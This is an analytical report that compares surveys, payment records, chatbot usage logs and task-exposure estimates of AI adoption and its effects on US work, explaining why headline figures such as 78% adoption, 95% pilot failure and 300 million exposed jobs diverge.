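The McKinsey figure is often attributed to another source. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption in 2025 at 88% of "surveyed organizations", the same as McKinsey's figure for that year. Bloomberg Law reported it as a Stanford finding and omitted the word "surveyed".

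Yotzov and colleagues know much more about their respondents. The Atlanta Fed and the Bank of England recruit executives by telephone, confirm their position and company, and pay them nothing. Paid online surveys of senior executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents in research Yotzov and colleagues cite. They also compared ten years of the American and British panels' answers about sales and employment with national statistics, and the two moved closely together. This is good evidence that the panels track economic growth, but a panel could do that and still contain too many firms that use AI.

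Yotzov and colleagues present the 78% as the share of American firms that use AI, but Allen, drawing on the same survey, describes it as an employment-weighted rate, in which large firms count for more. When every firm in the sample counts once, the rate is 69.4%. This is close to the four-country figure of 69% only by coincidence. The four-country figure averages the national results, including the American 78%, so it is not a simple count of firms either.

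The Bank of England's panel put AI use at 71% between November 2025 and January 2026, while the British government's telephone survey, which began in January, found 32%. Both counted firms that used any AI technology, so the wording of the question can't account for much of the 39-point gap. The rest must come from which firms took part, how the researchers weighted them, and who answered the survey.

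### What payment records show

Ramp has repeatedly criticized the Census survey. When it launched its index, Ramp (2025) accused the government of "vastly underreporting" AI adoption and asked whether sales chatbots or engineers coding with AI counted as using AI to produce goods and services. The Bureau's interviews supported the complaint. Some businesspeople told interviewers that the question didn't apply to them because they didn't think their business produced goods or services, according to a Bureau document that Ramp quotes. Others answered no but later in the interview described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

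Yet rewording the Census question closed little of the gap. In September 2025 about 44% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, 34 points above the Census rate. In December, after the Bureau broadened the question, Ramp's rate of 46.6% was still 29 points higher. By September 2026 the gap was 31 points.

Most of the remaining difference probably reflects who Ramp's customers are. Ramp acknowledges that they are larger than most US firms, grow faster than average and "skew high-growth and tech-forward". In 2025 it called the objection that such firms adopt AI more readily "a fair criticism", but replied that its method also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. However, the Census rate includes free tools and is still much lower.

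Firm size explains only a little of the difference. Ramp's September rates were 50.0% for small businesses, 62.5% for medium-sized ones and 65.7% for large ones. If 95% of its customers were small, as 95% of US firms are, its overall rate would be about 51%. This estimate is approximate because Ramp bases its size classes on revenue as well as staff numbers. Small businesses on Ramp are about twice as likely to pay for AI as small businesses in general are to use it. There is also a gap within industries. In accommodation and food services, Ramp found that 33% of its customers paid for AI, while the Census rate for the sector at the end of 2025 was 8%. Even if the sector's rate has since grown as fast as the national one, it would now be about 11%.

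*Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (JPMorganChase, 2026) provides a second set of payment records, from a much broader group of firms: 4.6 million small businesses with Chase accounts. In 2025, 12% of them paid for generative AI, and smaller shares paid for other kinds, such as marketing tools. The shares for all six kinds add up to about 21%, but some firms paid for more than one, so between 12% and 21% paid for some kind of AI. That is well below Ramp's 50% for small businesses, even though Ramp's figure covers a single month and JPMorganChase's covers a whole year.

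The two figures aren't strictly comparable. JPMorganChase's figure includes businesses with no employees, which pay for AI less often than employers with similar revenue, and Ramp's figure is from a later date. The bank would also probably miss a subscription that a firm paid for from an account elsewhere. But both companies observed payments instead of asking questions, and their results still differ by a factor of at least two. Logged data avoid the errors people make when they answer a survey, but a company's customers may still not be representative of all businesses.

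Payment-based estimates also depend on which payments are classified as AI. In the summer of 2025 Ramp reported that adoption had slipped. A month later, Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025) announced a revised model that better captured some pay-per-use spending and new kinds of subscription. AI features inside other software are even harder to detect. In December 2025 Ramp put Google's adoption at 4.3% of businesses but warned that this was probably too low, since many firms get Google's Gemini models free with their office software. Payment records can also overstate use because, as Benaich points out, a company can pay for a subscription that its staff rarely use.

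Ramp has at times omitted that its figures describe its own customers. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) gives 50.4% as the share of "U.S. businesses" paying for AI in March and charts it against the government's 18.9%. In mid-2026, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* stated that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's index has since risen by at most one percentage point a month. Even at that pace, it would take more than three and a half years to rise from October's 56.8% to 100%.

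Payment records are more useful for showing how unevenly businesses use AI. In October the median paying firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that engineering teams account for 72% of the spending Ramp can assign to a department. An adoption rate counts a firm with one cheap subscription the same as a firm that spends thousands of dollars a month on each employee. The spending figures are therefore a better guide to how much work AI does than the 55.9% adoption figure.

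### From 23% to 78%

Part of the gap between the Census rate and the Atlanta Fed's comes from whether the average is weighted by firms or by jobs. Allen gives the share of firms and of jobs in each size class, and Willison gives the Census rates for the same classes up to early October 2026. Weighting these rates by firms, and then separately by jobs, gives two national rates from the same survey answers.

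| Staff | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI | Points added to the firm-weighted rate | Points added to the employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% | 21.9 | 6.1 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All firms | 100% | 100% | | about 23 | about 34 |

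Firms with 250 or more staff add less than half a point to the firm-weighted rate and almost 23 points to the employment-weighted rate. (The 34%, as noted earlier, is somewhat too low.)

Reweighting the Census answers could not produce the 78% figure, however. Even if every firm with 250 or more staff used AI and smaller firms kept their Census rates, firms using AI would employ only about 68% of workers. So executives at smaller firms must have answered the Atlanta Fed very differently from how such firms answer the Census Bureau.

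Allen's figures show that firm size alone does not explain the gap between the Atlanta Fed and Census surveys. Firms with 250 or more staff made up 27.4% of the Atlanta Fed's sample, and 69.4% of firms overall reported using AI. Even if every large firm reported using it, at least 58% of the smaller ones must have too. In the Census survey, almost a year later, the rates for firms with fewer than 250 staff ranged from about 23% to 34%. Applying the Census rates to the Atlanta Fed's mix of firm sizes gives 31%, less than half the rate its executives reported.

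These comparisons favor the Census survey because they set its October 2026 rates against answers from November 2025. Comparing figures from about the same time shows the steps more fairly.

| Late 2025 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau, each firm counted once | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed, firms using large language models, weighted by employment | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed, firms using any of seven AI technologies, weighted by employment | 78% |

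Weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the lowest rate and the highest. Another 24 points come from firms that picked something on the Atlanta Fed's list but not text generation by language models. The list includes data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a factory could count as using AI without anyone there using a chatbot.

Other causes account for at least the remaining 22 points. The Census question covers every kind of AI, and some of the firms in its 32% presumably use machine learning but no language models. If the Bureau had asked only about language models, its rate would have been lower and the gap larger.

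### Measured causes and conjectured ones

Allen says that differences in sampling and in whether surveys count firms or people are "likely" the biggest reason the American surveys disagree. Researchers have measured the effect of these differences, but the steps above suggest it is smaller than Allen implies. Weighting raised the Census rate by 14 points and the Atlanta Fed's by 9. The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the gap between the executives' rate and the Census rate to weighting, which also seems overstated for the American figures.

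The effect of wording has been partly measured. The Bureau's broader question added about seven points, and responses to the Atlanta Fed's survey show how much a broad list of technologies adds. Allen also suggests that Census respondents may still think the question is about substantial use. That is plausible, since some of them had answered the older question, but nobody has tested it. The time windows also differ, so a firm that uses AI once a month might well tell the Atlanta Fed that it currently uses AI and truthfully tell the Bureau that it hadn't used it in the past two weeks.

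In late 2025, 10% to 11% of Census respondents ticked "do not know". If all of those firms had been using AI, the Census adoption rate would have been about 29% instead of 18%. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are best placed to know what their firms do. But a chief executive who has approved an AI project may count the firm as a user before anyone is using it, and a manager lower down may not know that the project exists. Allen doubts that unapproved use by staff still explains much of the difference in adoption rates, because executives already report high rates.

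Allen suspects that social desirability may now inflate executives' answers, but the evidence for this is indirect. In surveys by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected larger productivity gains from AI than employees did, which could reflect either a wish to impress or better information.

Allen doesn't discuss non-response, which could matter as much as any of these. About one in ten firms answers the Census survey, and the Atlanta Fed's respondents agreed to answer questions every month without pay. If firms that use AI are more willing than others to do that, the panel's rate would be too high at every firm size, which fits the pattern in the data. The broader question would produce the same pattern, so these figures can't separate the two explanations.

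Allen recommends the Census rate for the share of American businesses that use AI, and treats the 78% as an upper bound on the share of people with access to AI tools at work. Both recommendations seem sound, although the 78% is a year old and access has very probably widened. The Census rate probably somewhat understates how many firms use AI at all, since the Bureau's supplement found workers using AI at 23% of firms when 18% reported using it in a business function. Ramp's rate is much too high for the country as a whole. Somebody likely uses AI for work at more than a quarter of US employers, but well under half.

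### Wide use, small reported effects

The executives who reported such high rates of use also reported little change. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than 90% saw no effect of AI on employment at their own firm over the past three years, and 89% saw none on productivity, defined as sales per employee. These percentages include firms that don't use AI. If only the 69% that use it could notice an effect, about 16% of those firms reported a change in productivity and at most 14% a change in employment.

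A survey like this can also easily miss small effects. Executives chose among five answers, from a large fall to a large rise, and an executive who suspected a gain of half a percent might reasonably have picked "no impact". To estimate an average, the researchers assigned 2.5% to every small effect and 7.5% to every large one, which gave a productivity gain of 0.29% over three years.

The researchers estimated the executives' own use in a similar way. In a typical week, 28% didn't use AI at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours, and 7% for more than five. The average of 1.5 hours depends on the number they chose for that last group, which would be about eight hours if they used the midpoint of each lower band. If the heaviest users really averaged 20 hours, the overall average would be about 2.3 hours. The average was also rising quickly. In Britain, it went from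 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

In the Census Bureau's supplement from the same winter, 95.7% of answers reported no change in employment, which supports the finding on jobs. That percentage probably describes only firms that use AI. Tabarrok notes that two years earlier, 5.4% of answers reported a change when only about 5% of firms used AI, which is hard to explain if the question went to all firms.

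In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, compared with 2.0% in the Census supplement, which covered six months. Some of the difference may be real, because McKinsey asked several months later and AI had improved by then. McKinsey's sample also leans towards large organisations, but that is a weaker explanation because the Census answers were similar at firms of every size.

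Both groups of executives expected much bigger effects to come. Those in the four-country survey predicted that over three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. McKinsey's figures are a reason to be cautious about such predictions. In 2025, 32% of its respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. That year, 39% expected a reduction in the coming year.

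### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

The best-known figure on the sceptical side comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, published in July 2025. According to its summary, reproduced in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI, and 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". The summary also says that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value, while most of the rest had no measurable effect on profit and loss. The confusion over what these figures count therefore began in the summary itself, which applies the 95% to organisations and the 5% to pilots.

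In an August headline, Fortune reported this as 95% of generative AI pilots "failing". The story, by Estrada (2025), introduced another measure of success, describing the successful 5% as achieving "rapid revenue acceleration". A pilot that saved a company $200,000 a year in clerical work would fail both Estrada's test and the test of "millions in value". It would pass the test of a measurable effect on profit if the company measured the savings. If the company didn't, it could accurately report "no measurable effect" but not "zero return".

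The MIT group's figures, as Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT* summarises them, don't support a 95% failure rate for pilots. For AI systems built for business use, 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into production. One in four organisations that ran a pilot therefore went on to use the system, and the 95% includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. General-purpose chatbots did better, since more than 80% of organisations had tried one and about 40% had deployed one, or roughly half of those that tried.

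The evidence for this widely quoted number was thin. Estrada says the number was based on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. If the 5% came from the interviews, it represents seven or eight organisations, and two or three more successes would have raised it by a point or two. Also, a pilot that began in early 2025 had barely had time to affect a company's accounts by July.

A day after Estrada's story, Fortune (2025) reported a contrasting finding from the same research, that staff at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their daily work while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions.

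The 95% figure covered only formal investments, so it left out most of the AI use the researchers had found. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) similarly used "fail" in its headline for investments that had shown no measurable return.

McKinsey's 2026 survey shows how much the definition of success matters. In it, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating earnings to AI, but only 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to it and also described its value as significant. A writer could report from the same answers that AI pays off at more than a third of organisations or that it disappoints 94% of them. Neither number is a failure rate for pilots. The MIT figure, from the middle of 2025, is too old to describe the systems companies are using at the end of 2026.

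## Workers' reports and usage records on hours and tasks

Workers can describe their own AI use, including how long they spent with it and what it saved them, whereas executives who answer for a whole firm have to guess at much of what their staff do. Much of the US evidence comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 working-age adults that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use to track generative AI. It is the source of the 41% figure for workers using generative AI on the job in November 2025. The share had reached 45% by May 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service.

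Three other organisations put similar questions to American workers in 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau published figures from its household survey in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The polling company Gallup publishes a quarterly series called *Artificial Intelligence*, and the research group Epoch AI polled 1,103 employed adults in July.

| Survey | When | Any use at work | Weekly use | Daily use |
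|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | May 2026 | 45% | 39% in the past week | 12% (November 2025) |
| Census Bureau | March 2026 | 55% | about 39% in the past week | about 13% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | 53% | 32% a few times a week or more | 16% |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | – | 43% in the past seven days | – |

The surveys differ by ten points on the share of workers who use AI at all, but those that asked about the past week nearly agree. The surveys define use differently. Gallup includes people who use AI a few times a year. The Census Bureau read workers a list of 11 tasks and counted anyone who had ever used AI for one of them, with a definition of AI that included voice recognition. Of the workers it counted as users, 30% hadn't used AI in the past week. Excluding them lowers the Bureau's 55% to the RPS figure.

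Headlines usually report the broadest measure of AI use. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reported Gallup's result for February 2026, when only 28% used it daily or weekly. Reports can also change the unit being counted. Gallup found in August that 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated AI, but further down the same page it described this as 49% of organisations. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) opens by stating that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, but the Census Bureau had asked whether anyone in the household had.

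The RPS recruits from a commercial panel of paid survey takers, who might use AI more than other workers do. Gallup and Epoch AI recruit by random sampling, so the close match on weekly use is somewhat reassuring. Question order matters too. The researchers first published a rate of 28% for August 2024, then revised their 2024 results after changing the order of questions, and the series now shows 33%. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) gives a similar warning about its October round, the first of a monthly tracker, because its wording differs from that of the March and July polls.

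### How much of each task

AI use looks less widespread when surveys ask about tasks rather than people. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed each RPS respondent the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Respondents ticked the tasks they did, then the ones they used AI for. For two out of five tasks, more than 20% of the workers who do the task use AI for it, but the share doesn't exceed 70% for any task. It reaches half or more for under 3% of tasks, according to Equitable Growth's summary of the same research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Workers in the same occupation who do the same task often differ over whether to use AI for it.

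AI also rarely does the whole task. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) asked about ten common kinds of office work. Of the workers who design software or computer systems, 57% use AI for it, but only 10% said AI does all or most of the job. For the other nine tasks that share was below 7%. "One in five" is the share who said AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, which 7% of respondents reported. The total reaches 20% because it includes everyone who reported at least one of the ten tasks.

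### From hours saved to a productivity figure

The RPS asks people who used AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Bick, Blandin and Deming use the answers to estimate the effect on the whole economy. They divide each user's saved hours by the hours that person worked. In November 2024 the average user had saved 5.4%, or 2.2 hours of a 40-hour week. When they include everyone who hadn't used AI, with a saving of zero, the share falls to 1.4% of all work hours. They then put the savings, hours and hourly wages into a standard model of aggregate production, which gives a 1.1% rise in productivity.

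A simple product reproduces the result:

productivity gain ≈ share of all work hours spent with AI × productivity gain in each of those hours

The researchers put the first term, the share of work hours spent using AI, between 1.3% and 5.4%. The middle of that range is about 3.3%, and a 33% gain in each of those hours gives 1.1%. The researchers published the 33% figure themselves, but it isn't a separate measurement, because they calculated it from the 1.1%, which rests on workers' reports of the time they saved. As an outside check, they note that 33% is in line with the average gain in several randomised experiments.

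Both terms have since changed. Workers spent 6.3% of their hours with AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. That is about 2.5 hours of a 40-hour week averaged over all workers, more than the 1.5 hours executives reported for their own use the previous winter. The share of hours saved rose from 1.41% in late 2024 to 2.17%, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. That works out to about 21 minutes saved per hour of AI use. If a 1.4% time saving still corresponded to a 1.1% productivity gain, as in the model, a 2.17% saving would mean a gain of about 1.7%.

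| If workers really saved | Minutes saved per hour with AI | Share of all hours saved | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half what they report | 10 | 1.1% | about 0.8% |
| What they report | 21 | 2.2% | about 1.7% |
| Twice what they report | 41 | 4.3% | about 3.4% |

Nothing in the calculation dampens an error, so a mistake in the reported savings carries over in full.

There is evidence for both the lower and the upper row. Programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and the RPS can't record such a loss because its lowest option is a saving of less than an hour. The U.S. Census Bureau did include that option, and 3% of people who had used AI in the previous week said they had lost time by using it, while another 10% said it had saved them none. Losses look more common when measured by task. Epoch AI found that about one in six AI-assisted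 tasks now takes longer than before, though some workers may be doing those tasks more thoroughly. The question about time saved also counts work that nobody would have done by hand. For example, a manager who has a chatbot write an unnecessary ten-page briefing can truthfully report having saved a day.

The main reason to suspect an underestimate is the top bracket, "more than 4 hours". A person whose agents do twenty hours of work in a week ticks the same box as one who saved five hours. In the Census Bureau's survey, 25% of the previous week's users saved less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four and 15% more than four. Assuming five hours for the top group, the midpoint for each other bracket, and a loss of one hour for the few who lost time, the average saving is about 1.8 hours per user. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, that is 1.8% of a 40-hour week,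 close to the RPS figure of 2.2% for the same quarter. Assuming ten hours for the top group would raise it to 2.5%.

The formula also counts non-users' time savings as zero, although a non-user may spend an hour a week correcting colleagues' AI drafts. The St. Louis Fed post adds that workers may take the saved time as leisure. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

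Workers report more positive effects from AI when the question is vaguer. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had a positive effect on their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done in their organisation.

Scientists report far larger savings. In a September 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. That is about 17% of a 40-hour week, roughly three times the saving of the average AI user in the RPS of late 2024. Even computer and mathematical workers, the heaviest users at that time, had saved only 2.5% of their hours. Some of the difference must be progress, since AI improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys, and scientists do a lot of the writing and analysis that it is good at. But the scientists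 relied on memory and guesswork as much as the RPS respondents did, and Google, which helped run the survey, sells the kind of tool it asked about. If the scientists overestimated by a factor of two, they would still be saving about three and a half hours a week.

### How software sorts conversations into tasks

AI companies can study how people use chatbots from the conversations they hold, without surveying users. The best-known published records are the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers Claude, and a 2025 study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues for OpenAI. There are too many conversations for people to read, so a language model classifies them. Anthropic has Claude answer the same questions about every conversation in its sample, such as whether it was for work, coursework or personal use. Claude also matches each conversation to a task, and Anthropic uses O*NET to link the task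 to the occupation that typically performs it. Claude is also asked how long the task would have taken without AI, so time savings calculated from these records are a model's estimates too.

Usage records are least reliable for linking tasks to occupations, because a classifier sees the text of a chat but usually not the user's job. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a clause in a contract, the classifier may label the chat "Edit written materials or documents". Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified under that task, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the chat records of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, compared with 22% in the RPS.

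Bick and colleagues compared the three companies' records and the RPS and found no pair with a correlation above 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Part of the disagreement presumably reflects real differences in who uses each product, since programmers favour Claude and office workers have Copilot on their desktops. The researchers also propose their own index as an alternative to the chat records, which may give them a reason to stress the disagreement. Neither point easily explains their example of editing, though, and they don't dismiss the records altogether. The two kinds of evidence agree on broad activities: writing is the most common use in both the ChatGPT study and earlier rounds of the RPS. The logs are a fair guide to what people do with chatbots but a poor guide to which occupations are doing it.

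Even a correct label on an AI session describes only what the AI worked on. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that, in a November 2026 study of research use, data analysis made up 34% of Claude sessions and an estimated 28% of researchers' time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of sessions and the second a share of hours, and neither measures how much of the analysis Claude did.

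### What "automation" means in the Economic Index

Anthropic divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated when the user gives Claude a task and contributes little or nothing else. This includes instructions such as "translate this document" and feedback loops, in which the user asks Claude to revise the result, for example by making an email more casual. The rest count as augmentation, where the person and Claude work on something together.

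The labels "automation" and "augmentation" describe how a person and Claude interact in a conversation, so they can mislead about jobs. If a translator has Claude write a first draft and then spends the afternoon rewriting it, the conversation is recorded as automation. So is one in which a shopkeeper translates a menu that would otherwise have stayed in one language. If a consultant builds a report with Claude over forty messages and then cancels a contract with a freelance writer, the conversation is recorded as augmentation.

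In the January edition, which used conversations from November 2025, the split between augmentation and automation was about even, with augmentation slightly ahead. The March edition, from Anthropic (2026), found that augmentation had risen slightly by February. Neither result covers how people use agents now. Anthropic acknowledges in the June edition that chat transcripts no longer fully capture AI use, because so many sessions are long tasks that Claude carries out by itself. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. A user who moves from chat to Claude Code has handed over much more of the work, and a split measured only in chat would miss that change.

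The June edition also links the usage of about 9,700 people to a survey they answered. About 30% of them work in computing and mathematics, against 4% of US workers, and only 12% are women, so their answers are weak evidence about the average worker. Anthropic concludes that these people use AI for more of their work than its records show, because they said AI could do a larger share of their tasks than Claude does in the records. But the survey asked what AI could do entirely on its own, so the answers are opinions about capability, and someone who had never used Claude for those tasks could give the same ones.

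### The claim that half of jobs use AI for a quarter of their tasks

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported in January that 49% of jobs "can now use AI" in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. Anthropic wrote in the March edition that about 49% of jobs "have seen" people use Claude for a quarter or more of their tasks. Axios had presented a record of what people did with one company's product as a measure of what AI can do. The Decoder wrote that 49% of professions have at least a quarter of their tasks carried out via Claude, which a reader could easily take to mean that Claude does a quarter of the work in those professions.

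"Jobs" here are occupations, and each counts once, however many people it employs. A task may also need few conversations to count as covered. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks and 200,000 workers who each do every task once a week, and a task counts as covered once 100 conversations in a week involve it. Five hundred conversations, spread evenly over five tasks, would put the occupation among the 49%, though AI would have helped with only one in 8,000 of the 4 million pieces of work its members did that week. The conversations needn't come from those workers, since a student practising bookkeeping can produce the same text as a bookkeeper. Anthropic says it can't conclusively identify the jobs of the people making requests.

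The words "have seen" suggest a cumulative count, in which a task stays covered once it has appeared in any sample. Such a count can't fall, and it tends to rise with each new sample as rare tasks turn up. This may explain some of the increase from 36% to 49%. The figure then stayed at about 49% for three months, while the share of workers using AI rose by nearly three points in the RPS. Anthropic noted that almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier ones.

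The 49% figure could well be too low as an estimate of how many occupations use any AI for a quarter of their tasks. Claude's records don't include the use of ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and in the RPS, more than 80% of occupations had at least one worker in five using AI. As an estimate of the share of work AI does, 49% is far too high.

### Checking, quality and hidden use

Almost all counts leave out the time people spend checking AI's output. Usage logs stop when the user closes the window, and the RPS question leaves workers to subtract the checking time themselves. The problem grows with agents, which produce more than anyone can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that reading everything their agents produced would take even the company's non-technical employees half of their working week. By August, agents working interactively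 with staff ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. This does not mean that AI does 86% (six-sevenths) of the work at Anthropic, because an hour of an agent's running time does not correspond to a fixed amount of human work, and some of its output goes unread.

Surveys give slightly better evidence of quality than logs, which contain AI's drafts but seldom show whether anybody used them. Workers told Epoch AI that they used 66% of AI's output with at most minor edits, including 6% with no changes, and that they mostly or completely reworked 5%. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing doesn't directly measure quality. Someone who doesn't notice a mistake will leave it in, and a careful writer may rewrite a good draft out of habit.

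Some workers also hide their use. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* repeats a news report's claim that nearly half of US employees use AI tools their employer has banned. That figure is third-hand, and it could be true only if almost every American who uses AI at work were breaking a rule. A smaller share would still matter, because employers can't see what staff do on personal accounts. AI companies record those conversations but don't know who the employer is or what it allows.

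## Estimates of jobs exposed to AI

Exposure estimates describe what work AI could do, whereas surveys and usage records show what people already do with it. The largest numbers in the debate over AI and work are exposure estimates: 300 million jobs worldwide, 80% of American workers, and nearly 100 million jobs in the United States. Researchers produced these numbers by judging which parts of each occupation in the O*NET database AI could do or speed up, then adding up the results. They did not count actual job losses.

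### From a list of tasks to a national figure

Many later studies borrow their method from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper sorts 19,265 O*NET tasks into three classes. A task has direct exposure if a worker with ChatGPT could finish it in half the time or less with no loss of quality. Tasks in the second class would reach that speed only with extra software built on the language model, and the rest have no exposure. Human raters mostly judged broad work activities, and GPT-4 separately judged every task.

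An occupation's score combines these labels:

exposure = share of tasks with direct exposure + δ × share of tasks that need extra software

The factor δ (delta) is the credit given to software that may not exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues reported results for δ at 0, 0.5 and 1, with 0.5 as their standard. Tasks that O*NET lists as core to a job count twice as much as supplemental ones.

An invented insurance claims clerk, with four core tasks and two supplemental ones, shows how the scoring works.

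| Task | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Write letters to claimants | 20% | Direct exposure |
| Check claims against the firm's records | 20% | Needs extra software |
| Update customers' files | 20% | Needs extra software |
| Inspect damaged property | 20% | No exposure |
| Translate documents | 10% | Direct exposure |
| Train new staff | 10% | No exposure |

The clerk's exposure is 30% if only ChatGPT counts, 50% if software gets half credit (the standard score) and 70% if it gets full credit. If a rater decided that checking the translations would use up the time saved, the standard score would fall to 40%. The weights also don't account for how long each task takes. If inspections filled half the clerk's week and the other tasks shrank in proportion, the standard score would be about 31%.

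Researchers and others then scale the score up to the whole workforce in different ways, each of which has produced a famous number. Suppose the country has 100,000 of these clerks, each earning $45,000 a year, with exactly half their tasks exposed. Counting everyone in an occupation with at least half its tasks exposed gives 100,000 exposed workers, but changing "at least half" to "more than half" gives none. Adding up the exposed half of each job gives the equivalent of 50,000 full-time jobs. Counting the pay for that half gives $2.25 billion a year in wages. Someone who reads 50% exposure as half the clerks losing their jobs gets 50,000 job losses.

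### 80% of workers

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers are in occupations with exposure of at least 10%, and 19% are in occupations with exposure over 50%. The 10% threshold is low. A task counts as half exposed if ChatGPT alone would not halve the time it takes, but software that somebody could build would. An occupation therefore reaches the threshold if a fifth of its tasks are half exposed, even if ChatGPT alone would not halve the time for any of them.

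The 19% estimate is more sensitive to how much weight software built on the language model gets. In the human raters' labels, 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed when only the language model counts, and up to 49% have at least half exposed when that software counts in full. The researchers made no prediction about timing, and their measure doesn't distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one.

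### 300 million full-time jobs

The figure of 300 million exposed jobs comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at Goldman Sachs. They classed 13 of O*NET's 39 broad work activities as open to automation and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is level 4, and analysing the cost of medical care at all US hospitals is level 6. They gave occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work an exposure score of zero.

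Hatzius and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of all work in the US and Europe, and 18% worldwide, is exposed to AI. They wrote that AI "could expose the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs" worldwide. That total adds up fractions of jobs, so four people with a quarter of their work exposed count as one full-time job. To illustrate how many jobs might actually be lost, they assumed that AI would replace workers wherever at least half of an occupation's work was exposed. On that assumption, AI would substitute for 7% of US employment, complement 63% and leave 30% unaffected.

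The global estimate of 300 million jobs is hard to reproduce. If it represents 18% of all jobs, there would be about 1.7 billion jobs, yet more than three billion people work worldwide. Eighteen percent of them would be around 600 million. The economists may have left out some countries or kinds of work, but they don't explain in their text which jobs the 18% is a share of.

They tested their assumption about how difficult a task AI can do. The exposed share of US work was 14% with much weaker AI and 27% with much stronger AI, compared with 25% in the main estimate. Stronger AI raises the share only slightly, probably because it does harder tasks within the same 13 activities. Allowing for robots raised the exposed share to 35%.

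### 11.7% of wages

Project Iceberg, a group that includes researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, weighted exposure by pay. Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills used in 923 occupations. They treated a skill as automatable if a tool exists that language models can use for the relevant tasks. These skills account for 11.7% of US wages, which the researchers put at about $1.2 trillion. Technology occupations alone account for 2.2%, or $211 billion. (The dollar amounts don't quite match, since if 2.2% is $211 billion, then 11.7% is about $1.1 trillion.)

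The 11.7% is a share of pay, not of workers, and Chopra and colleagues state that the index doesn't predict job losses. The index overstates exposure by assuming that a skill AI has shown in one setting carries over to every other. It also understates exposure, because it counts only tools already on the market and leaves out robots and anything the strongest models can do without a packaged product.

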